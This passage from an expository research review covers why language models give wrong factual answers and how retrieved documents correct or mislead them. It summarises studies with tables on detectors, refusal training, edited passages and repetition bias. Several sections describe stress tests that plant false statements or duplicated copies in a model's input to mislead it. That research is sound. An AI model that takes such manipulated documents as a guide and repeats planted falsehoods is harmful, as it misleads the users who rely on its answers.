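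An associated error may not be frequency-driven. The test shows that the answer depends on the subject's name, but Cheang's team did not count how often the wrong answer appears with that name in the training text. If a model guessed a father's surname from his child's, its answer would also depend on the name, even if the model had learned nothing about the family. The 1% figure for the least popular subjects suggests that such guesses rarely passed the threshold.

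### How far the similarity is built in

Cheang's team found further similarities between associated errors and correct answers. For each kind of answer, they compared the hidden states at the last position across different questions, on a scale where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. In the early layers, the similarity was about 0.9 for every kind. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, because information about each subject had made the states diverge. It was still about 0.5 for unassociated errors, because the prompts' shared wording had more influence on those states.

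*Contrastive Projection* (2026) found a similar contrast by translating differences between hidden states into words. Names of real people brought up facts, such as alternating current for Tesla and radioactivity for Curie, while fictional names produced only fragments of the names. This comparison shows whether a model has any facts to recall about a person, but not whether those facts answer the question.

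The labelling method guarantees part of the similarity. It labels an error as associated if blocking attention changes it a lot, so associated errors are bound to resemble correct answers in how much they rely on that attention. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to two other tests, in which they corrupted the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last position. Both changed associated errors about as much as correct answers. But these tests are not fully independent of the labelling method, because a change at the subject's name affects the answer largely through the same attention. The team also applied the threshold only to errors, so correct answers that barely depended on the subject stayed in the correct group. A fairer comparison would have sorted correct answers in the same way.

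### Detecting the errors and training models to refuse

Many proposed lie detectors for language models look for signs of error in the hidden states. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such a detector works. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Cheang's team tested five signals on LLaMA-3-8B, the first three of which come from inside the model:

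| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed gave similar results, 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones. The model tends to repeat an associated error as consistently as a fact.

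The labelling may also explain some of this. As the invented example shows, the probability of a confident answer can drop more when attention is blocked, so the method probably picks out confident errors more often than uncertain ones. A detector based on probability would miss the confident ones.

Refusal training had the same problem. The team trained the model on 1,000 errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. The model refused 82% of new questions of the same kind after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors. The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it could not distinguish the two.

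Both models date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models. They had to complete the sentence without reasoning first. The method requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't repeat it on the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Whether the right answer was there

A model that makes an error by relying on associations may still lack the right answer. To find signs that the right answer was stored but overridden, researchers have to look for it in the same computation that produced the wrong one.

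In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from PopQA, a set of mostly obscure facts compiled by Mallen's team. The models failed to rank the right answer's first token highest on 358 to 426 questions each. The researchers called a failure readable if the model's middle layers favoured the right answer's first token over the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question, such as other birthplaces.

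Three methods of decoding the models' layers detected the right answer in 23% to 43% of failures, depending on the method and the model. Some of these detections are probably due to chance, since a control trained on random labels flagged 10% to 15% of failures. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so which failures appear to contain the right answer depends on the method used.

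At the last layer, the model gives every token a score, called a logit, and the highest score wins. The outcome depends on the margin:

margin = logit of the right token − logit of the strongest wrong token

Ruscio and Thompson split each logit into two parts. The baseline is the score a token would get from the model's average hidden state across all the questions, and the rest comes from the particular question. The wrong token had the higher baseline in 67% to 82% of failures. Common tokens also tended to have higher baselines, with a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.57 between baseline and log frequency in a sample of Wikipedia text. Common words therefore start with an advantage, like the favourite in the opening toy example.

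To test how much this advantage matters, the researchers changed the final hidden state and checked whether the right token now ranked first. One change removed the direction associated with token frequency. Another set the right token's score to a level typical of the model's successful answers, and a third did the same for the strongest wrong token.

| Change | Failures corrected | Random change of the same size |
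|---|---|---|
| Remove the frequency direction | 1.7–5.4% | 0.5–2.1% |
| Reset the strongest wrong token | 2.6–7.6% | Not reported |
| Reset the right token | 83.0–92.2% | 0.0–0.6% |

Removing the frequency direction often narrowed the gap but seldom closed it. In five newer Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the removal corrected only 0.7% to 1.1% of failures, no more than a random change did. This is good evidence that a bias toward common words is not the main cause of these models' factual errors.

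The experiment is weaker evidence about frequency-driven errors as a whole, because it concerns how common a token is in general, and a token may be only part of a name. When GPT-J named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, Google's general popularity would show up in the baseline, but any special association between Google and Bell Labs would belong to the part that depends on the question. Removing the frequency direction leaves most of that association in place.

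The other two changes give more direct evidence on it. If unusually strong rivals caused most failures, resetting the rival should have corrected many of them, but the usual problem was weak support for the right answer. There are two reservations about this result. First, another wrong token can take over when the strongest one drops, and in the eight-model experiment the reset raised some rivals that were already weak. Second, most of the subjects are obscure, and Cheang's team found hardly any associated errors for such people, so questions about famous people might give a different result.

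The results hint that rival answers matter more when the right answer is readable. In the Qwen3 models, Ruscio and Thompson matched readable failures with unreadable ones that had similar margins. After they raised the right token's score in the 4-billion-parameter model, the original wrong token still scored higher in 50% of readable failures, compared with 20% of unreadable ones. The other four models differed in the same direction. A strong wrong answer outscoring a fairly strong right one would produce this pattern, though the researchers don't claim to have established that.

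They also found questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, such as "Q:" instead of "Question:". Each of the eight models had 18 to 45 such pairs. Copying the hidden state from the successful version into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, made the correct token the top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying in a hidden state from a different question did so in at most 12%. The models had evidently stored these facts, and a trivial change in layout determined whether they answered correctly, as typing errors did for the *Seinfeld* question.

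None of this is a practical remedy, because raising the right answer's score requires already knowing the answer. Even with the score raised, the full answer was correct in only 30% to 38% of the failures, because the model often began with the right token and continued with the wrong name. The published results replace an earlier version in which a processing mistake distorted the final scores. The researchers have withdrawn that version's conclusion that the models fall into two types.

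For larger models, the evidence comes from their answers. Calderon and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not state directly, and at most a fifth of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. The models also had more trouble with reversed questions, such as which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played their first show. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When given multiple-choice options, the models did about as well or better on the reversed questions. They could recognise answers they had failed to produce, which can be explained without a competing answer.

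### Knowing the figures and picking the famous name

Comparison questions can also reveal knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues tested ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The questions covered ten kinds of figures, including city populations and the heat of chilli peppers. The researchers asked about each pair in 12 ways, varying the wording and the order of the names. They also asked the models for each figure separately.

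Ranking the pairs by the models' own figures gave clearly more correct answers than the models' direct choices did. The smallest models' direct choices were barely better than chance. (When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers counted the one nearest the truth, which makes the models' knowledge look somewhat better than it was.)

Famous things are often bigger, so choosing the famous one can look like knowledge. The researchers therefore selected pairs in which each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the other cues. They measured a cue's influence with a risk ratio:

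risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer ÷ accuracy when it favours the wrong one

A ratio of 1.2 would mean, for instance, 72% accuracy when the cue favors the right answer and 60% when it favors the wrong one. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity, estimated from page views, and about 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence. For co-occurrence, the researchers used word vectors to estimate how closely a name is associated with words such as "longest" or "shortest", rather than counting documents.

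So models leaned towards popular names, even when this contradicted figures they could give when asked. But the strongest cue in every model was the order of the two names in the question, which has nothing to do with the training text. The ratio for name order was almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. In the largest models, the ratio for the accuracy of their own figures was about 1.5. These models relied on their figures more when the two numbers were far apart, while the smallest models did not.

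Reasoning before answering raised the accuracy of three Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their choices still often contradicted their own figures. In a sample of the reasoning, Lehmann and colleagues found many cases where the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. All ten models are small by current standards, and the trend with size suggests that today's leading models would make fewer of these errors.

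### Knowing both facts and naming the wrong scientist

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested much more capable models, though the models' developers have since released newer ones. Their test, TrapQA, includes 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, was a foreign member of the Royal Society and never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and asks whether this is Edward Witten or Albert Einstein. The answer is Witten, but a model that ignores the last condition may choose Einstein.

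The team also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, such as whether Einstein received the prize. This shows how often a model chose the wrong person despite answering both of these questions correctly:

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% |
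| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.3% |

Reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates may be misleading because Gemini helped write the questions. The last column may also overstate what the models knew, since the separate questions were yes-or-no and a model could guess the right answer. Even so, failing to apply facts the models knew explains many of these errors more naturally than ignorance does.

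Hu's team attribute the failures to frequency in the training text. In simplified form, their mathematical model gives the odds of the tempting answer as:

P(tempting) ÷ P(right) ≈ (frequency of the tempting association ÷ frequency of the right one) × (strength of the tempting path ÷ strength of the right one)

In this formula, a path's strength is the probability that it leads to its own answer. To keep the mathematics simple, Hu's team assume that the details of the question do not change the model's preference between the two candidates, so the more frequent association wins almost by definition. They acknowledge that details can matter in practice, and the models' mostly correct answers suggest that the details usually do.

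The team had no access to the training text, so they could not measure these frequencies. They did test whether fame explained the errors, using a score based on page views, article length and external links. In every row of the table, the model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others.

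Abdallah's team found the opposite for Claude and Gemini, which did worse when the wrong options were popular. The difference may come from the design of TrapQA, whose questions depend on a fact that rules out the wrong scientist. Models are more likely to know such a fact about someone famous. Models that got only one of the two separate questions right made more errors when they missed the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist. Hu and colleagues conclude that the tempting association must be specific, such as one between a scientist and an award or institution. That would fit the definition of a frequency-driven error, but only counts of those associations could confirm it.

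The rest of TrapQA consists of 500 everyday choices. The introductory example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The questions contain the deciding condition, so missing facts can't explain these errors. The tempting options came from word associations that people gave in a psychological study, and these associations are at best a rough guide to what is frequent in training text.

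TrapQA also helps check Cheang's detection results, because its errors were not selected by blocking attention. On the scientist questions, three detectors that read the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66, and three based on the model's uncertainty had 0.53 to 0.58. The labelling method therefore can't be the only reason such errors are hard to detect. A separate checking program that compared the answer with profiles of both scientists reached 0.99. Giving the models the profiles before they answered worked almost as well. DeepSeek without reasoning then got 3.4% of the questions wrong and Claude with low reasoning 0.2%, and the other six configurations made no errors.

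## When a retrieved document contradicts the model's memory

Profiles of the two scientists nearly eliminated the errors on TrapQA. But a document can correct a wrong answer only if the model uses it, and a model that has memorized a different answer may not. Researchers studying this usually create the contradiction themselves so they can tell whether an answer came from the document or from memory.

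### Swapping one name in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, edited passages to change the answer they gave to a question. One question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and its passage records the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. Their software replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and changed nothing else. A model that then answers "Taiwan" is following the passage, and one that answers "Germany" is relying on memory.

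They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated:

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose that, for 100 such questions, a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. The ratio is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. It excludes the other 30 answers, although some of them also come from memory. For example, one edited passage named "Hodgson" as the Yankees' opponent for baseball's American League title. The model answered "the astros", but the scoring program didn't count this as the original answer, "the Houston Astros". Other answers came from neither memory nor the passage. One passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", and the model translated the name as "the oiled bird".

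The main model, T5, had a ratio of 29.5% on questions from its own training. The ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training and 1.5% on those whose answers had not. The 1.5% figure doesn't prove that the model read carefully, because it may have answered correctly from the original passage without knowing the answer beforehand, and so had no memory to fall back on. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises the same problem with low ratios.

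These numbers are now out of date. Longpre's team trained T5 to answer from a single passage, and it relied on memory more when the training passages often lacked the answer. Adding edited passages to the training cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two sets of questions for a model trained with several passages at a time. Much of the resistance therefore came from how researchers had trained the model to read.

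### Passages written from scratch

Swapping a name also leaves the rest of the passage describing the old one. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage that says London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", and a human reader might also have suspected a mistake.

Xie's team therefore had ChatGPT write new passages. They first asked a model a question and had it explain its answer. They then picked a different answer of the same type and asked ChatGPT for a passage supporting it, such as one in which Jeff Dean rather than Demis Hassabis is chief scientist of Google DeepMind. They discarded passages that didn't support the new answer, and questions on which the model changed its answer when shown its own explanation. When the prompt contained two of the new passages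 and nothing supporting the original answer, the eight models kept their original answers to PopQA questions only 2% to 16% of the time.

Some of these passages were true. GPT-4's original answers were wrong on 49% of the questions, and the team kept wrong answers in the test. In one case, a model had named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage written to contradict it gave the correct name, Otto Preminger. A model that readily follows a coherent passage can therefore be corrected by it as easily as misled.

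The models kept their original answers more often when the prompt also included a passage supporting them. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 kept its answer about 65% of the time and ChatGPT 43%. Xie's team call this a strong confirmation bias, but ChatGPT's figure is below the 50% expected of an unbiased model. The effect of popularity is more telling, as GPT-4 kept its answer about 80% of the time on questions about the most popular subjects.

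Coherence may not fully explain why models follow these passages. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital. Expanding the statement into a coherent passage made the false answer more probable in every model. But in Pythia 2.8B, placing an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, irrelevant text often had the opposite effect. Rewording the question could change a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more, so results from a single prompt are weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

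### Popular facts and changeable facts

If the answers models saw most often in training are the hardest to change, frequency-driven errors will be especially hard to correct. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, distinguishes how often training text stated a fact from how consistently it did so. He could measure neither directly, so he used the subject's Wikipedia page views for frequency and the number of edits to its entry in the database Wikidata for consistency, where fewer edits suggest a more settled fact.

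He tested five models on 450 PopQA questions. Each prompt contained one false sentence, for example that David Nutter had directed a film by Gus Trikonis. In the first condition, the sentence simply came before the question. In the second, the model had already answered the question, and the user's next message presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. These are the percentages of questions on which the models adopted the false answer, for the least and most popular thirds of the subjects:

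| Model | Sentence alone, least popular | Sentence alone, most popular | After answering, least popular | After answering, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

When the sentence came alone, popularity mattered only for Llama. Once the models had committed themselves to an answer, four of the five gave up answers about popular subjects much less readily. (DeepSeek's low figures partly reflect the quarter of its replies that gave neither answer. The paper's discussion also gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but that is its rate for the obscure ones.)

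Popularity predicted which answers resisted correction by a retrieved document, but the number of edits did not, and the two measures were unrelated. However, Jeripity Venkata counted all edits to the subject's entry, not just those to the fact in question, so this was a weak test of consistency.

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gave a different result when it compared static facts with facts that change over time and facts that depend on one's point of view. In the talk *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, co-author Augenstein (2026) reported that a fact's changeability predicted resistance to a document better than its popularity did. Models gave up static facts more easily than changeable ones. This is surprising because training text contradicts itself about changeable facts, which might be expected to leave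 a model unsure and easy to persuade.

The two studies may describe different kinds of fact. PopQA consists mostly of settled matters such as who directed a film, where many edits may show only that an entry's editors are active. Sport has both settled facts, such as who won a particular final, and changing ones, such as who the reigning champion is. Fouilhé's team mention that Argentina were men's football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. If the DynamicQA result applies here, a report of that final would correct a model's answer about the reigning champions less reliably than its answer about a single past match.

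Frequency doesn't matter in every model either. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models relied on memory more for frequently mentioned countries, but they found no such effect in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on far more text may firmly store facts about even rarely mentioned countries. Another possibility is that the general word counts they used to measure frequency don't match those models' training data.

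### What the prompt asks for

Instructions made a bigger difference than popularity. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five adopted the false answer every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini adopted it between 6% and 12% of the time, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%.

Memory also interferes little when the task is simply to restate what the prompt contains. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models turn true and false data into sentences. The sentences based on false data were only 0.05 points less faithful on a scale from 1 to 5. There were exceptions, such as when Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620, the real date. Another language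 model assigned the scores. With a judge that agreed less well with human readers, the difference was more than three times as large.

Familiarity with a passage can affect how well a model answers questions about it, even when the model doesn't repeat a memorized answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the real names and numbers in Wikipedia passages with invented ones and asked questions that required some reasoning. All nine models did worse on questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, but their wrong answers rarely matched the original passage. A wrong answer about an edited passage therefore doesn't by itself show that the model used a memorized answer instead of the document.

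### When a false passage replaces a right answer

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, avoided the main weakness of Longpre's ratio by first asking each question without any documents. They then changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer, and calculated:

misleading rate = right answers replaced by the planted answer ÷ all questions first answered correctly

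The experiment compared two instructions. One told the model to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth" even if they seemed mistaken. The other let the model use the documents but told it to prefer its own knowledge if they contradicted well-known facts. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had correctly answered "Tomb Raider". When given a passage edited to support "Uncharted", it switched to that answer only under the first instruction.

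Across 15 systems, the document-first instruction raised the misleading rate by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the question set. These are some of the rates on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the false answer in the passage:

| System | Documents first | Own knowledge preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
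| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Search-R1 | 49.6% | 41.3% |

Search-R1, a model trained specifically to use search, was among the easiest to mislead. With unedited passages, the document-first instruction made almost no difference to average accuracy on TriviaQA, so no gain there offset the extra errors. The editing was reasonably sound. Human reviewers passed 88% of 1,000 sampled passages on every criterion, and excluding those that failed slightly widened the gap between the instructions.

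GPT-5.6 gave up about a fifth of its right answers even under the document-first instruction, whereas GPT-5.5 accepted nearly all of Jeripity Venkata's false sentences without any instruction. The newer model may be more careful, but the tests also differ. Zhou's team counted only questions the model could already answer, and they swapped names in existing passages, which may have left clues to the change, like the Washington Monument. Jeripity Venkata put the false sentences in the user's message, so some of the models may have been agreeing with the user rather than relying on a document.

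### Search assistants and outdated answers

Search assistants face naturally occurring contradictions because facts change after a model's training ends. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed since the tested models' training, such as an athlete's club or a company's chief executive. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with its own web search. They also gave Luna and six open-model set-ups the same saved search results and let them open the pages.

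When the models had to judge whether a claim was accurate, they were right about half the time without search. Search raised their accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points.

The remaining errors often occurred when the model opened no pages. In August 2026, Walters's team asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and said he was, citing PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna's search terms included Chriss's name and title, which probably favoured older pages that named him.

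With the saved results, answers based only on snippets (the short extracts in a list of search results) were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For sport, the open models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%, though the 2.1% is one error in 48 answers. These comparisons don't prove that opening a page prevents errors, since the weakest model, Qwen3-8B, also opened the fewest pages.

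The outdated answers may also have come from the retrieved snippets rather than from memory. For 70% of the sports facts, at least one snippet gave the athlete's old club, and for 72% at least one gave the new club, so the models often had both answers in their input.

A further experiment kept the claims fixed and varied the evidence. Each of 50 claims stated that an athlete still played for a former club. The table shows how often three models accepted it (totals vary because some replies were empty):

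| Model | No documents | Search results | Current page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

A document seems able to correct Gemma's memory, provided that the model reads it. In all 14 of its failures with search results, Gemma opened no page. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, accepted far more outdated claims with search results than without documents. The transfers came after its training, so without documents it was probably rejecting or declining claims that it couldn't check. The search results then gave it grounds to accept some of them.

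Walters's team also looked for the competing clubs in the models' hidden states. When Qwen3-8B failed, the new club was ahead at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. This resembles a strong memory overriding the evidence, but the prompts stated the old club as a fact before presenting the page that named the new one, so the old club's support came from the prompt as well as from training.

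These errors can't separate frequency from age either, because the new club became correct only after training ended.

### Correcting a wrong answer without spoiling right ones

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues gave 500 trivia questions to compressed versions of the same two models. When a model had answered a question correctly without documents, they counted how often an edited passage made it change its answer. When it had not, they counted how often an unedited passage led it to the correct answer.

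| Model | Instruction | Right answers replaced | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Documents first | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Own knowledge preferred | 50.5% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Documents first | 63.8% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Own knowledge preferred | 54.2% | 72.9% |

A true passage corrected most of the wrong answers under either instruction. The instruction to put documents first made false passages more damaging but did not make true ones measurably more useful.

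A plain report of the result should therefore correct many models that wrongly name the favourite as the winner, especially if the prompt contains the report itself and not just a link. The correction is less certain when the subject is famous and the model has already answered earlier in the conversation. A document is most likely to introduce a new error when it is false or out of date and the prompt tells the model to trust it. Augenstein reports that direct conflicts are rare in real search results, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject a document.

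None of these studies selected wrong answers that appeared more often than the right ones in the training text. Many of the errors that Zhou's passages corrected may have been guesses, which are probably easier to correct than a wrong name that the training text repeated thousands of times. Instructing a model to prefer its own knowledge on well-known facts helps it keep a right answer about a famous final when a retrieved report is false, but the same instruction could lead a model that has wrongly learned that the favourite won to reject a true report.

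## When retrieved documents repeat one another

Most of the contradiction experiments described so far gave the model a single passage that disagreed with its memory. A real search returns many pages, and several may carry the same story. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and many of the matching articles were not in it. Most of the copying came from news agencies, shared ownership and syndication.

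When retrieved documents repeat one another, a wrong name can appear more often than the right one in a model's input, even if only one writer made the mistake. Repetition bias is a model's tendency to favour a claim because it appears several times in the input, even when no new source supports it.

### Scoring a preference for a source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented facts so that models could not answer from memory. They took descriptions of 373 fictional people, organisations, places and other things, and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables. In one pair, one table listed Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The researchers had thirteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, choose between the two answers.

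The sources were invented too. They included government agencies ("Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), newspapers, named individuals and social media users. The source preference score measures how much naming the sources changes the answer:

source preference = P(answer A | tables with sources named) − P(answer A | same tables, no sources)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. If that rises to 0.62 when the registry supplies the 1986 date and a social media user supplies the other, the score is 0.12 in the registry's favour. The subtraction removes any bias the model has toward one of the dates. Many models are also biased toward the first table or the second, so Schuster's team presented every pair in both orders.

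Overall, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger stated circulation, but not when the same numbers were labelled "Article ID", so they were not just reacting to large numbers.

### Two users, or one user twice

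Schuster's team then set the strongest kind of source against the weakest. One table came from a government agency, and the support for the rival answer varied. The last column shows how far the average preference moved compared with one user's table against the agency's:

| Support for the rival answer | Users | Copies of the table | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, one table each | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
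| Two users named on a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user's table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

Repeating the table affected these models much more than adding a second user did. A second copy added about 30 points when there was one user and about 28 when there were two, while a second user added only 4 to 6. A model that counted sources would do nearly the reverse, treating the first two cases alike and ignoring the repeated table in the third. With two copies, all 13 models switched to the social media answer, whether or not the second copy had a new user's name on it. The effect of repetition was even stronger when neither answer had a named source.

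Exact copies increase both the number of times the words appear and the number of separate documents, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Paraphrases can help because they add documents without repeating the wording.

### Paraphrases against distinct documents

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested how models respond to paraphrased documents using GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents. One question is whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Four models first answered without documents. Naphade then gave them up to ten documents that all opposed their answer, either distinct web documents or paraphrases of a single one.

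| Model | Flipped by distinct documents | Flipped by paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

(The last two columns are averages over the answers that flipped.)

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents in every model, but only when there were enough of them. For Llama, distinct documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, and paraphrases changed more as the number grew. The initial advantage of distinct documents isn't good evidence that diversity influenced the model, since it was present even with a single document. A paraphrase may be less persuasive than an original.

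The paraphrases' later lead is also open to doubt. GroupQA averages fewer than five documents on each side of a question, so a typical question can't supply ten distinct opposing documents, whereas a language model can write any number of paraphrases. If the paraphrased sets were longer for this reason, their length may explain part of the difference.

Naphade also started some trials with one document on each side. The models then changed their answers less often. Adding distinct documents influenced Llama more than adding paraphrases did, although some smaller models still followed the paraphrases. So an explicit contradiction in the input may weaken repetition bias, at least in a large model. Schuster's models still showed the bias even though their input always contained two contradictory answers, but they had no prior knowledge of Sarah Kim to use instead.

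GroupQA leaves out the documents' sources and dates, so a model could use only the text to judge whether the documents were independent. Its questions are also contested, so a changed answer is not necessarily wrong.

### Repetition without a rival answer

Repeating a document barely changes a model's accuracy when every document supports the same answer. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four models about fictional events and gave them one to five documents, all supporting the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B was right 72.6% of the time with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five documents of different types, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, it was right 87.8% of the time. *CUE-R* (2026) likewise found that duplicating a passage changed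 whether Qwen3 8B was right on at most 4 of 60 questions.

Variety may have helped in Ross's experiment because a mixed set is more likely to include a document that the model can read easily, rather than because the sources agreed. The same Llama model was right 84.6% of the time when given a single encyclopedia entry, but 61.9% when given a single social media post.

Copies do matter without a rival when the model has to decide whether to believe a claim at all. Metales's team showed four models false claims about invented people, attributed to invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. These are the percentages of 80 false claims that the models accepted:

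| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as one would expect when the reports were their only source of information.

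Llama 3.2 3B showed almost the opposite of Schuster's result here, although it was one of Schuster's 13 models. Three copies of a text from one outlet never persuaded it, but the same text under three outlets' names did most of the time. The tasks differ, since Schuster's models had to pick one of two answers, while the models here could reject the only answer offered. Repeated text therefore doesn't win in every setting. More copies can also be less persuasive, as ten identical copies persuaded Llama 3.2 3B and phi4 less often than three did.

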